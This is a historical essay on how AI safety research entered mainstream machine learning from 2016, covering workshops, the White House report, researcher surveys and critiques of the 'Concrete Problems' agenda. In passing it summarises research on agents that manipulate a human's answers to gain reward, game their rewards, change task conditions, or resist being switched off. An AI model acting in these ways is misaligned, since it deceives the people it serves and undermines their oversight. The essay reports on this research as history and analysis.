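Jessica Taylor and Andrew Critch, two of the researchers behind MIRI's second agenda, also helped organise "Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild", a workshop at a mainstream machine learning conference. Workshops at large conferences in the field let smaller groups discuss a single topic. This one first met on 23 June 2016 in New York at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), then that December in Barcelona at NIPS (now called NeurIPS), and in August 2017 at the next ICML.

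### The calls for papers

Jacob Steinhardt sent out the first call for papers, *CfP* (Steinhardt, 2016), in April, two months before "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" appeared. Besides Taylor and Critch, his co-organisers were Tom Dietterich, Percy Liang of Stanford and Adrian Weller of Cambridge. They proposed three themes:

- Robustness concerns inputs that are new to a system, or that somebody has designed to mislead it.
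- Adaptation concerns large changes in a system's surroundings, including cases of "zero distributional overlap", where nothing it meets in use resembles its training data.
- Monitoring concerns how people can judge for themselves whether a large system still works, and how they can step in when it does not.

Somebody who built self-driving cars or surgical robots, the two examples in the call, could have submitted a paper on any of these themes without thinking about superintelligence. But the themes suited MIRI too. The organisers asked how an agent should act when it is uncertain about its loss function (an objective that a system minimises), the starting point of Russell's research. They also asked about tools that let people "meaningfully intervene", which is close to the shutdown problem. They wanted methods with performance guarantees, and hoped to make AI "robust and beneficial in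 the long run". The Future of Life Institute had used "robust and beneficial" in its open letter the year before.

The conference treated the workshop like any other. ICML's *All workshops at a glance* (2016) lists it among 12 workshops that day, including one on music recommendation and one on geometry.

Dylan Hadfield-Menell of Berkeley and David Duvenaud of Toronto joined Steinhardt, Liang and Weller in organising the December workshop, and none of the organisers was from MIRI. In a second *CfP*, Steinhardt (2016) thanked three sponsors: the Open Philanthropy Project, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which studies threats to human survival. The organisers dropped the words "in the long run" but added a theme called "value learning", about how to make sure that a system reflects its users' values. Weller (2017)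 listed "value alignment" and "reward hacking" in *Final call for Papers for ICML 2017 Workshop on Reliable Machine Learning*.

The conferences' own programmes left these additions out, as a comparison with NIPS (2016) and ICML's *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild* shows:

| Workshop | Themes in the call for papers | Themes in the conference programme |
|---|---|---|
| ICML 2016 | Robustness, adaptation, monitoring | The same |
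| NIPS 2016 | Robustness, awareness, adaptation, value learning, monitoring | Robustness, awareness, adaptation, monitoring |
| ICML 2017 | Robustness, awareness, adaptation, monitoring, value alignment, reward hacking, human factors | Robustness, awareness, adaptation |

"Awareness" here means that a system recognises when its own predictions are unreliable.

The organisers may have thought that value alignment would put off people browsing the programme. Or they may just have added topics after writing the summary, since organisers usually have to propose a workshop to the conference months ahead.

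None of the three calls mentions superintelligence or artificial general intelligence, or uses the phrase "AI safety". Existential risk appears only in a sponsor's name. The organisers were not concealing these concerns, since the first call gave MIRI's name beside those of Taylor and Critch, and Steinhardt had published his views on catastrophic risk a year earlier. But a researcher could take part in the workshop without accepting, or even knowing about, the argument that had led some of the organisers to set it up.

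### Talks and papers in Barcelona

Most talks at the December workshop were about making ordinary systems work. D. Sculley presented a checklist for testing machine learning systems in production, Ian Goodfellow spoke on inputs designed to fool neural networks, and Mykel Kochenderfer described the validation of a new aircraft collision avoidance system. Another talk covered bugs in machine learning software that an attacker could exploit. Of the 12 talks on the programme, only Anca Dragan's, "Learning Reliable Objectives", has a title about what a system's objective should be.

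According to CSER, the workshop also had 29 papers, all "in AI safety". Krakovna used a narrower standard, relevance to long-term safety, and picked out six papers from the whole conference, which almost 6,000 people attended. Three of the six came from this workshop, though she was choosing highlights and may have passed over other relevant papers.

One of her three was *Towards Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Stuart Armstrong and Jan Leike, about agents that collect reward while still learning what the reward is. Such an agent may have an incentive to influence what it learns. Suppose a robot will cook or clean depending on what its owner says she wants. It expects 10 points for cooking and 4 for cleaning, and thinks the two answers are equally likely, so it can expect 7 points if it asks a neutral question. It gets 10 if it words the question so that she always says "cooking".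 Armstrong and Leike discussed ways to reduce this incentive. In the Berkeley game, the robot would gain nothing by influencing the human's answer, because the answer does not change what she wants.

In a poster titled *Should Robots Have Off Switches?*, Smitha Milli, Hadfield-Menell and Russell examined the drawbacks of rewarding robots for compliance in the off-switch game. Milli and her colleagues returned to the subject in their 2017 paper on obedience.

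Zachary Lipton and colleagues wrote the third paper, about a fault in a widely used learning algorithm, the deep Q-network. A simulated car may learn, after many crashes, to stay away from a cliff. Its recent experience then contains no crashes, and as the network keeps training on that experience, it gradually forgets that the cliff is dangerous, and the car drives off it again. Lipton and colleagues called this a "Sisyphean curse". Their remedy, "intrinsic fear", uses a separate model of how likely each state is to lead to a catastrophe within a certain number of steps.

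The paper on intrinsic fear would interest anyone who trains robots, whatever they think of Bostrom, because the fault it addresses already existed. The other two papers depend more on the early framing. Their results have little practical use until a robot can influence its owner's answers or resist being switched off, and in 2016 hardly any learning system could do either.

### What a workshop provides

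CSER said it sponsored the workshop because such meetings "embed safety in the wider field, and provide a publication venue". A doctoral student who had spent a year on off switches needed to publish the work, and reviewers at a main conference might not have seen why the problem mattered, whereas the workshop's organisers already thought it did.

They also required relatively little. For the 2017 workshop, Weller and his colleagues wanted papers of at most four pages, and set an early deadline for people who needed an acceptance before they could arrange to travel. Reviewers could see the authors' names. Acceptance by sympathetic reviewers is weaker evidence of quality than acceptance by a main conference, but easier entry is probably worthwhile when a subject has few results and most of its researchers have never met.

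The label also helped. The December organisers wanted to strengthen "reliability engineering for machine learning systems", a goal few computer scientists object to. This may have attracted researchers such as Sculley and Kochenderfer, who had useful experience of keeping real systems working. It also made the number of papers a poor measure of how many researchers shared the sponsors' concerns.

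Workshops cost little to support. Open Philanthropy recommended $6,771 for a later NIPS workshop on machine learning and computer security, and $3,500 for best-paper awards at a workshop on trustworthy machine learning. Its grant to Russell's center was about 820 times as large as the one for the security workshop.

### Two days at Carnegie Mellon

In the week after the New York workshop, Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh held two days of meetings on safety and control for AI. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy co-hosted the public meeting on 28 June. In Carnegie Mellon University's *Workshop on Safety and Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the organisers gave a commercial reason for the subject, writing that many technical leaders now believed the main limit on the use of AI was how confident people could be in its safety. *Workshop Explores How Artificial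 Intelligence Can Be Engineered for Safety and Control* (Spice, 2016) reported that William Scherlis, who organised the event, saw "a window of opportunity" to build safety into AI engineering while its methods were still forming.

Most of what is known about speakers' remarks on superintelligence comes from the published notes of an attendee interested in the "control problem", or how people could control machines more intelligent than themselves. The notes include a warning about selection bias, because they leave out much of the more ordinary material and so make superintelligence look like a frequent topic.

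According to the programme in Carnegie Mellon University's *Recorded Sessions* (2016), Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, Andrew Moore of Carnegie Mellon, Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute and Dario Amodei spoke on 27 June at a technical meeting the university held to prepare for the White House's public meeting. The 17 speakers at the public meeting, however, came from universities, companies and government agencies, and none represented an institute concerned with long-term risk.

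Horvitz discussed ways to catch "unknown unknowns", such as running several models together and examining any problem that one of them detects. He also discussed wireheading, then turned to superintelligence, which he called the "elephant in the room" and the reason some people had come. According to the notes, this amused the audience. Horvitz argued that scientists had to respond to the concerns of the public and some experts, but he did not say whether he thought the concerns were reasonable.

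Moore, the dean of computer science, said that he was giving the consensus of his school. He said AI could soon save many lives, but he feared that an accident in the next 12 to 24 months would frighten the public and freeze research, because people would notice one death and overlook hundreds of lives saved. He also wanted engineers to be explicit about trade-offs. If a self-driving car must choose between hitting a deer and slightly raising the risk to its driver, he said, its engineers have to write into its program a number for how many deer a person is worth.

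Andrew Grotto, of the National Security Council, made a similar argument from the history of genetically modified crops. In his account, Europeans rejected the crops in the 1990s over a few health incidents and ignored their benefits.

This gave researchers a motive for safety work unrelated to superintelligence, since anyone who wants AI research to continue has a reason to prevent accidents. But Moore and Grotto were also worried about public fear itself. The attendee thought their strategy made perfect sense only if worries about long-term safety were completely unfounded. This is a fair objection to calming the public, because some of the fear is justified if the long-term danger is real, but it is too strong as an objection to preventing accidents, which is worth doing either way.

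Mallah came closest to the early framing. He spoke about instrumental subgoals and loss of control, and warned that a machine whose values were slightly wrong along one dimension could do great harm. Nobody asked him a question in the panel that followed. The attendee suspected that part of the audience had dismissed Mallah as an outsider, but did not find out what people thought.

Amodei mostly summarised "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". He thought the public paid too much attention to very advanced AI, and described long-term concerns about it as "extreme versions of accident risk". He thought it was too early to work on them directly and that the best way to prepare was to make current systems safe. He made much the same argument to Baum that August. If the long-term concerns really are extreme versions of accident risk, researchers can work on the same problem whether or not they accept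 the early framing. Mallah had described the same failures, including reward hacking, but presented them as steps towards a loss of control.

On the public day, Jason Matheny, the director of IARPA, the American intelligence agencies' research organisation, named four requirements for AI systems: verification, validation, security and control. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark had grouped their research priorities under almost the same headings, though the overlap may not mean much, since verification and validation are old engineering terms. In one panel on government action, no speaker would say that the government should regulate the design of AI systems. The speakers preferred standards, certification and cooperation with developers.

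The attendee was surprised that almost nobody there took long-term safety seriously, and wrote that the sceptics did not seem to know the research. The attendee later admitted, in reply to a reader, not having asked any of them about it. The notes are therefore better evidence of what the speakers said than of what the 70 to 100 people in the room believed. The attendee also gave an early version of the view that the field had merely changed its vocabulary, writing that Google's paper was essentially similar to much of MIRI's work in somewhat different language, and that mainstream researchers had received it better.

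### The White House report

On 12 October 2016 the White House published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a report by the National Science and Technology Council. It followed five public workshops attended by more than 2,000 people in total. The report's chapter on safety reprinted the descriptions of all five problems, including the cleaning robot example, from "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which had appeared less than four months earlier.

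The Council agreed with what it called the consensus of private-sector experts, that machines with general human-level intelligence were at least decades away. MIRI's August workshop, by contrast, had started from the assumption that they might arrive within 20 years. The Council concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy". It argued that the government should do almost exactly the same things in the near to medium term whether or not the fears were justified: deal with the security, privacy and safety risks already visible, and fund some research on longer-term capabilities.

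This was convenient because it let officials support safety research without taking sides. It assumed that work on present risks builds the ability to handle later ones, which Amodei had claimed in Pittsburgh but nobody had yet shown. It also failed for some policies, such as slowing down research on more general systems, which would make sense only if the fears were justified.

The Council's main recommendation on safety was that AI researchers and safety professionals work towards "a mature field of AI safety engineering". It compared AI to other engineering fields in their early stages, when talented amateurs relied on intuition, and hoped that AI would also acquire established theory and trained professionals.

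MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* called the result "very promising" and quoted from the 161 responses to a public request for comments. In its submission, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main professional society, urged the government to fund a discipline of AI safety engineering, but also wrote that most AI researchers were sceptical of "superintelligent AI" as Bostrom described it. It saw no conflict between these positions because it regarded losing control of an AI system as no different from losing control of any other autonomous machine.

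Bostrom also replied, on behalf of the Future of Humanity Institute, and recommended four "shovel ready" research topics: scalable oversight, interruptibility, reward hacking and value learning. His recommendations overlapped with those in the other submission, which started from the opposite view of superintelligence. Bostrom was still motivated by long-term concerns, and he presented the topics as especially promising for addressing them. He valued interruptibility because people would need to be able to stop even highly capable systems in an emergency.

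### Joining the near term and the long term

By 2019 some organisers were openly trying to bring the two groups together. Krakovna (2019), in *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report*, describes a workshop that she helped to organise at the International Conference on Learning Representations, with this as one of its main goals. About 100 people came. The organisers sorted the subject by what the engineer has to do, and not by how far off the danger is:

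| Area | The task | Topics |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Define the system's purpose | Reward hacking, side effects, preference learning, fairness |
| Robustness | Make it withstand disturbances | Adaptation, verification, worst-case robustness, safe exploration |
| Assurance | Monitor and control its activity | Interpretability, monitoring, privacy, interruptibility |

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had treated fairness and privacy as neighbouring subjects, but fairness was now grouped with reward hacking, and privacy with interruptibility.

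The 35 papers that the organisers accepted were less balanced than the scheme. Krakovna counted five on long-term safety. Fourteen were on adversarial examples, which are inputs constructed to fool neural networks, and only two were on fairness. Long-term papers made up 14% of the total, compared with the roughly 10% she had picked out in Barcelona, though the two figures are not strictly comparable.

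Some of the five papers tested older ideas in experiments. Ryan Carey tested quantilisers, which MIRI had studied only in theory, in altered versions of two standard control tasks and a pinball game. In each, the reward the agent saw differed from the true one. The quantiliser avoided exploiting the difference and earned more true reward than an imitator or an ordinary reinforcement learning agent. David Krueger and colleagues studied agents that make their own task easier by changing the conditions. For instance, a household robot that has to predict whether its owner will want coffee could wake her early so that the answer is nearly always yes. Krueger's group produced this behaviour in experiments and showed how to avoid it.

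The panels discussed whether research for one group helps the other. Participants agreed that interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, is useful for every safety problem. They also observed that an agent that games its reward has in effect found an adversarial example for its reward function, so defences against such examples might help with reward hacking. One participant warned that solutions may not transfer even between similar problems, because a fix for a present-day system may not be general enough. Amodei and the White House had both assumed that solutions would transfer.

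### Meetings in 2025 and 2026

Conference workshops still use the language of reliability. The announcement for NeurIPS's *Reliable ML from Unreliable Data*, held in San Diego on 6 December 2025, begins with shifting distributions, chatbots that users have tricked into breaking their rules, and people who game algorithms. Apart from the chatbots, these topics could have appeared in Steinhardt's calls. Workshops now cover policy too. Open Philanthropy recommended $12,545 for a workshop on technical AI governance at ICML 2025 in Vancouver, according to Longterm Wiki's *International Conference on Machine Learning*.

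Researchers mainly interested in advanced AI now also have their own meetings, where they use the terms that the 2016 organisers left out. Gleave's talk *AGI Safety* (2023) opened a two-day workshop in December 2023. In *AI: What If We Succeed?*, a talk at a later workshop, Russell told the audience that "almost no one" thought it impossible for AI to exceed human capabilities, and that most of them agreed on the need to plan for it. In Pittsburgh, the mention of superintelligence had amused people. The audience explains part of the difference, since most people who attend a workshop on advanced AI already accept the premise.

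The Berkeley center has run its own workshop every year for a decade. It planned to invite about 250 researchers, practitioners and policymakers to the tenth, on 4–7 June 2026 at Asilomar in California, according to CHAI's *10th Annual Center for Human-Compatible AI Workshop* (2026). The organisers asked for posters on provably beneficial AI, assistance games, formal verification, guardrails for language models, AI governance and the effects of AI on society.

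## How machine learning researchers responded

Most people at the workshops of 2016 had chosen to hear about safety, so their opinions are weak evidence of what the rest of the field thought. Some well-known researchers publicly dismissed worries about advanced AI, and many others seem to have been politely uninterested. In surveys from 2016 onwards, a majority accepted part of the argument, though few thought the problem urgent. Researchers who studied fairness and engineering safety objected instead that the new agenda's supporters were looking for the causes of accidents in the wrong place.

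### Dismissal

Andrew Ng, a Stanford professor who was then chief scientist of the Chinese company Baidu, made the best-known dismissive remark when he said that fearing superintelligent machines was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. At a symposium during the NIPS conference in December 2015, he used the star system Alpha Centauri instead of Mars. According to *The AI Wars* (Conn 2015), neither Ng nor Yann LeCun, the head of Facebook's AI research, wanted to spend time on human-level AI, because they thought it was so far off. LeCun had signed the open letter on "robust and beneficial" AI earlier that year, so signing it did not commit anyone to Bostrom's worries.

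Ng's comparison is a reasonable argument against studying superintelligence in 2015 if researchers could do the same work just as well later. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, told the symposium that researchers could not count on this, and that early research would provide a framework for building smarter systems responsibly. Ng did not object to other people doing the work, and said he was glad that some were studying the ethics of AI. His argument does not apply to research on failures that already happen, such as a game-playing agent that circles a lagoon for points.

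LeCun also made an objection that does not depend on timing. He said AI would lack the basic instincts that make people harm each other, and he saw no reason to build a self-preservation instinct into a machine. Omohundro's earlier argument that self-preservation follows from almost any goal is a reply to this.

Some critics regarded safety research as hostile to their field. Russell and colleagues complained that people had called their research priorities "anti-AI", a description they "vigorously contest".

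In early 2016 Bostrom spoke at the conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) in Phoenix. In *Philosophy in the Face of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Duke University with a grant from the Future of Life Institute, called Bostrom the conference's most controversial speaker in recent memory. Conitzer saw colleagues complain on social media that the invitation gave Bostrom undeserved credibility. Others recommended keeping an open mind but did not endorse what he said. In a panel afterwards, Oren Etzioni, the director of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, got a laugh by saying that the talk had been blissfully free of data, though he admitted that the subject made this unavoidable. Tom Dietterich, then AAAI's president, doubted that an intelligence explosion would happen and asked what experiments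 could test the idea.

Conitzer attributed the hostility to the field's history. More than once, early AI researchers had promised a great deal, then lost funding and respect when their methods failed outside small examples. Those who stayed learned to work on narrow technical problems, and some stopped calling their work AI at all. Talk of superintelligence sounded to them like the kind of hype that had already damaged their careers. Many also thought AI still lacked several necessary components, since earlier successes such as chess had depended on special-purpose techniques.

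If Conitzer was right, researchers objected to the kind of argument as much as to its conclusion, and a paper that proposed experiments was more likely to persuade them than a book of philosophy. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" raised different concerns, for which Dietterich's question had an answer, but it did not answer his question about an intelligence explosion.

### Etzioni's poll

Later that year, Etzioni polled AAAI's fellows, a group of senior researchers, and published the results in *MIT Technology Review* under the headline "No, Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity".

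Etzioni had asked the researchers one question, about when people would achieve superintelligence. Of those who answered, 67.5% thought it would take more than 25 years, about 7.5% expected it sooner, and a quarter did not expect it at all. Etzioni described 25 years as "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that few experts considered AI a threat.

In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Russell and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, replied that asking experts when superintelligence will arrive cannot measure how dangerous they think it is. Russell was one of the fellows who had answered "more than 25 years", so by Etzioni's reasoning he saw no threat. Dafoe and Russell pointed out that people who expect the worst of climate change to be decades away do not think it harmless. They added that the same answers would have supported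 the headline "75 percent of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable".

Etzioni had wanted to correct the survey that Bostrom relied on. For that survey, Müller and Bostrom had questioned four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013, and they reported the results in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Dafoe and Russell argued that the two sets of results agreed about timing, since more than half of the earlier respondents also gave dates more than 25 years away for a 50% chance of human-level AI. Müller and Bostrom had also asked about harm, and among the 100 most cited AI researchers, more than half of those who replied saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would be bad or extremely bad for humanity.

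The earlier survey also had weaknesses. Some of its respondents came from conferences on the philosophy of AI and on artificial general intelligence, and their attendees are probably unusual. According to the blog Slate Star Codex, the full sample gave existential catastrophe an average probability of 18%, but the most cited researchers gave it only 8%.

Etzioni's poll is fair evidence that few senior researchers expected superintelligence soon. In his response to Dafoe and Russell, he apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, but maintained that his article contributed unique data. According to Amodei, Etzioni had no similar objection to the new research agenda.

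*AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) quotes two researchers, Dubhashi and Lappin, who called the probability of a technological singularity "exceedingly small" for the foreseeable future and said that most leading AI researchers agreed. The paper objects that this misrepresents what researchers think, and that their opinion would not settle the matter anyway. The second objection applies equally to surveys that favour the other side.

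### Polite indifference

Looking back in 2026, one safety researcher who had been about to start a machine learning doctorate in 2016 called that year the start of a "respectful response" era. By this account, other researchers had openly mocked AI safety before then, but afterwards they treated it like any other specialism. At conferences, the researcher would explain that AI safety meant stopping AI from taking over the world and killing everyone, and a stranger would reply that this was cool and go on to describe their own work on computer vision. The researcher felt like a member of a cult whose beliefs everyone was too polite to discuss.

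The same researcher remembers Yoshua Bengio, a leader of deep learning, moving quite quickly from something like "this is nonsense" to thinking that a few people should probably work on the problem, although there were more pressing ones. Russell had less influence among deep learning researchers than his reputation might suggest. Some dismissed him as a specialist in "good old-fashioned AI", the approaches that came before machine learning took over the field.

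This account comes from one participant, who cared deeply about the cause and was recalling events ten years later. Conitzer's essay from the time partly supports it, because he assumed that most of his colleagues had shrugged at Bostrom's talk and gone back to work. The silence that followed Richard Mallah's talk at Carnegie Mellon that June is also consistent with it, though the silence could have had other explanations.

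The remark about Russell suggests another reason why "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" was better received than earlier writing. Its authors worked on deep learning, so nobody could dismiss them as old-fashioned or as philosophers. Because the wording of the problems and the people presenting them changed at the same time, it is hard to tell which made colleagues more willing to listen.

### The survey of 2016

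*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) provides much better evidence about ordinary researchers. The survey went to 1,634 people who had published at the NIPS or ICML conferences in 2015, and 352 of them (about 21%) replied. Each respondent answered a random selection of the questions.

Respondents read an extract from Russell's argument that a machine may set variables that its objective leaves out to extreme values. Asked whether this pointed to an important problem, 70% said it was at least moderately important (31% moderately important, 34% important and 5% one of the most important in the field). Another 19% said it was not important, and 11% said it was not a real problem.

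Far fewer saw it as a priority yet. When Grace and colleagues asked how valuable it was to work on this problem now, compared with other problems in the field, 63% chose "less valuable" or "much less valuable", and only about 8% thought it more valuable.

*Slate Star Codex*, whose author disclosed that he was the lead author's boyfriend, took this to mean that researchers found the argument plausible but saw little point in working on the problem at the time. The blog estimated how many of them ought to be worried. About half saw at least a 10% chance of AI surpassing people at every task within ten years, about 40% thought an intelligence explosion more likely than not, and 70% accepted Russell's point. If these beliefs were independent, 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.7, or 14%, would hold all three, but only 5% ranked the problem among the most important. The 14% is only a rough guess because the beliefs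 may not be independent, and the share holding all three could be anywhere from 0% to 40%.

A researcher can also, without contradiction, believe that a problem is real and that nobody can usefully work on it yet. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposed experiments meant to answer this doubt.

Grace and colleagues also asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research. About 47% wanted it prioritised more or much more than it was then, 41% about the same and 11% less. Very few people worked on safety in 2016, so "about the same" amounts to indifference. But the survey contradicts the claim that serious AI researchers saw no need for the subject.

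The respondents may not have been typical. Grace and colleagues did not mention the topic in their invitation, which should have reduced replies from people with strong opinions about it. They also compared respondents with a random sample of non-respondents and considered the differences small. But the non-respondents averaged about 4,500 citations and 11 years in the field, compared with 2,700 citations and nearly 9 years for respondents, so the survey somewhat under-represents established researchers. The organisers also had an interest in the subject. Several worked at Bostrom's institute, and the funders included the Future of Life Institute and Open Philanthropy.

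Respondents' forecasts depended heavily on how the question was worded. They gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers within 45 years. When they were asked a logically similar question, about when people could build machines to take over every occupation, they gave a 50% chance within 122 years. Researchers do not seem to have had settled opinions about advanced AI, and small differences between surveys mean little.

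### Later surveys

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the answers of a larger group to many of the same questions in 2023:

| Question | 2016 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Russell's problem is important, or among the most important | 39% | 54% |
| It is harder than other problems in the field, or much harder | 33% | 57% |
| Society should give safety research more priority, or much more | 47% | 70% |
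| Chance that the argument for an intelligence explosion is broadly correct (median) | 41–60% | 41–60% |
| Chance that AI is vastly better than people two years after surpassing them at every task (median) | 10% | 10% |
| Chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction (median) | 5% | 5% |

The first comparison is approximate, because the 2023 report labels the second-highest answer "very important" where the earlier one has "important".

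Support for safety research rose by 23 percentage points, far too much to be explained by sampling error. Respondents also rated its priority relative to the present, and there was much more safety research in 2023 than in 2016, so the later respondents wanted an increase on a larger base. The typical researcher wanted more safety research, but views on the claims specific to the early framing, an intelligence explosion and human extinction, hardly changed.

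Another question allows a more direct comparison between the translated problems and the early framing. Respondents in 2023 estimated how likely it was that some leading AI systems would have each of 11 traits by 2043. About 82% thought it likely or very likely that such systems would find unexpected ways to achieve their goals, which is close to a description of reward hacking. Respondents rated "take actions to attain power" the least likely trait, and it was the only one with a median below an even chance. That trait corresponds to instrumental convergence, one of Bostrom's main ideas.

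Despite this support, many researchers remained sceptical. In 2023, 55% of respondents said that people's concerns about future risks from AI came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research. Respondents still did not generally consider Russell's problem more valuable to work on than other problems.

The surveys cannot establish whether the reframing of 2016 caused the growing support for AI safety research. Grace and colleagues collected their answers between 3 May and 28 June 2016, and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" appeared in June, so their survey measured opinion at about the time the paper came out. Later surveys did not include a question about whether respondents had read it. AI also improved greatly over the same years, and researchers saw more of its failures, both of which could have increased support.

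Public concern about chatbots cannot explain most of the increase in support, which came earlier. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) had already found 68% in favour of giving safety more priority, though its definition differed from the one used in 2016. A 2022 survey with the original definition, conducted some months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, found nearly as much support as in 2023.

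The definition is very broad, covering work to make algorithms easier to interpret, formal verification and policy research, as well as long-term existential risks. Somebody who considered *Superintelligence* worthless could still want more research on almost everything on the list, so the 70% figure is limited evidence of fear of advanced AI. It also suggests that the reframers had chosen a good approach, since most of the field could support a broad definition of safety.

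Only 15% of the people contacted in 2023 took part, and newer surveys have asked different questions:

- In the summer of 2024, researchers at University College London surveyed 4,260 AI researchers. Tech Brew (2025) reported that 54% saw more benefits than risks in AI, 33% saw about as many of each and 9% saw more risks. The team also asked what worried respondents most, and Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* concluded that for most it was not an existential threat.
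- Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, and 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The least concerned were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety. Field took this as a reason to explain the ideas better, but people may equally have avoided reading about a subject they already thought unimportant.
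- Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November on a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced systems. In 2023, about 35% had said that slower progress would make them most optimistic for humanity, and 38% had preferred faster progress.

The people who build the most advanced systems have also become more outspoken. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the American government to support an international effort to make it possible to slow automated AI research deliberately. It warns that capabilities may accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". One signatory was John Schulman, who co-wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" in 2016, when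 he and his five co-authors thought it unnecessary to discuss such scenarios. The signatories are not a random sample and may be a minority at their companies.

Conitzer's writing changed in a similar way. In 2016 he thought AI researchers had no clear way to study superintelligence usefully. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, argues that the abilities of current systems make it plausible that AI could design better AI, which would design better AI in turn. He uses game theory to analyse whether to start this process when someone else faces the same choice. In his account, the progress of AI systems turned his subject from a futuristic idea into a practical one. Recasting AI safety as machine learning research probably helped create a group of people ready to work on the problem, but it did not by itself persuade the field that the problem was close.

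### An accident in Arizona

Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe, then at the AI Now Institute in New York, also objected to the new agenda, though they did not think it exaggerated the dangers of AI. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024), written for a 2020 workshop, compared three of the five problems with failures in real deployments.

Raji and Dobbe discuss the death of a woman hit by a self-driving Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. The car hit her because its software had not identified her as a pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk. They present this as a case of unsafe exploration, since Uber was collecting data on public roads to improve its system. A machine learning researcher might also call it distributional shift, if the system had seen few people crossing in such places. Both descriptions suggest that engineers should make the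 software better at recognising pedestrians.

But Uber was testing the car because the software was not yet reliable, and put an operator behind the wheel to take over when it failed. The operator was looking at a phone. This resembles the gridworld in which an agent misbehaves when its supervisor is absent. Uber's managers could review how operators behaved on their drives, but the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, found that they "rarely did so". It attributed the accident to the company's "inadequate safety culture".

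To see why this matters, suppose the software misses one pedestrian in 10,000, and an operator who is watching the road prevents 99% of the resulting collisions. The car then hits one pedestrian in a million. If the operator spends half the time looking at a phone and prevents no collisions during that time, the car hits about one in 20,000. If engineers halve the software's error rate, the car hits one in 40,000. If a manager instead checks the recordings and gets operators to watch the road, the rate returns to one in a million.

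Raji and Dobbe found much the same in a fatal crash in Florida in 2016, in which a Tesla on Autopilot did not distinguish the white side of a truck from the sky. The car was interruptible in the sense that the driver could have overridden the system at any time, but he had come to rely on it and did not react. Orseau and Armstrong had studied what a machine learns when people interrupt it, whereas the difficulty in Florida was that the driver was not ready to interrupt.

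The technical failures still mattered. If Uber's software had recognised the woman, she would probably have survived however badly the company supervised its operators. Raji and Dobbe chose a handful of cases to illustrate an argument, so their evidence does not establish how often organisations are mainly at fault, but it does show that a list of design faults in a learning system does not fully explain why accidents happen.

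### What the word "accident" leaves out

Raji and Dobbe object that the 2016 paper's definition of an accident assumes the designer meant well and was surprised by the result. Uber expected its self-driving car to make mistakes. Calling the death involving the car an accident in the design of a learning system draws attention to the software rather than to the company's decision to test it on public roads with so little supervision.

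Sometimes the people who cause a side effect know about it and accept it. Netflix stood to gain from better recommendations, so it ran a public contest to improve them, which exposed private records of what its customers had watched. Some customers sued. An impact penalty would not have helped, because the harm came from the company's plan rather than from an unintended effect of its algorithm. Raji and Dobbe add that building a system can cause harm before anyone uses it, for instance to badly paid workers who label disturbing images.

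Raji and Dobbe wanted researchers to study ordinary engineering mistakes as well as flaws in theory, to base their lists of problems on real failures, and to let affected people help decide what a system should do. Like them, Amodei wanted evidence to correct researchers' guesses, but he expected to get it from experiments with learning agents rather than from accident reports. Gridworld experiments could not have revealed what went wrong at Uber, because they don't model how a company is managed.

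"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) had endorsed work on fairness and policy as separate subjects, which answers part of this criticism. It never presented its five problems as a complete account of the harm AI can do, and researchers have to divide up a large subject somehow, so it is unfair to accuse the paper of denying that organisations matter.

The answer works less well for the Arizona case, which does not fit on either side of that division. An engineer needs to know how attentive operators are before deciding how reliable the software has to be, and a manager needs to know when the software is likely to fail. If one group studies the software and another studies the company, each can do good work while nobody studies the two together. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) still made this kind of criticism five years later, in response to the International AI Safety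 Report.

### Safety and ethics as separate fields

By the early 2020s the division had become a split between research communities. In *AI Development for the Public Interest*, Andrus, Dean and colleagues (2021) compared research on AI safety, fairness in machine learning, and machines that work closely with people, such as self-driving cars. They argued that each field gains authority by treating a social problem as something technical methods can solve. For example, safety researchers turn the question of what a machine should do into the problem of inferring a reward function, and fairness researchers turn discrimination into a choice between statistical criteria.

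Andrus and colleagues were partly criticizing AI safety from inside the field, since one of them worked at Russell's center. Yet they gave extinction as the field's characteristic risk and assigned accidents to the research on robots and cars. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had defined its subject as accidents five years earlier, but these critics still identified AI safety with its early framing.

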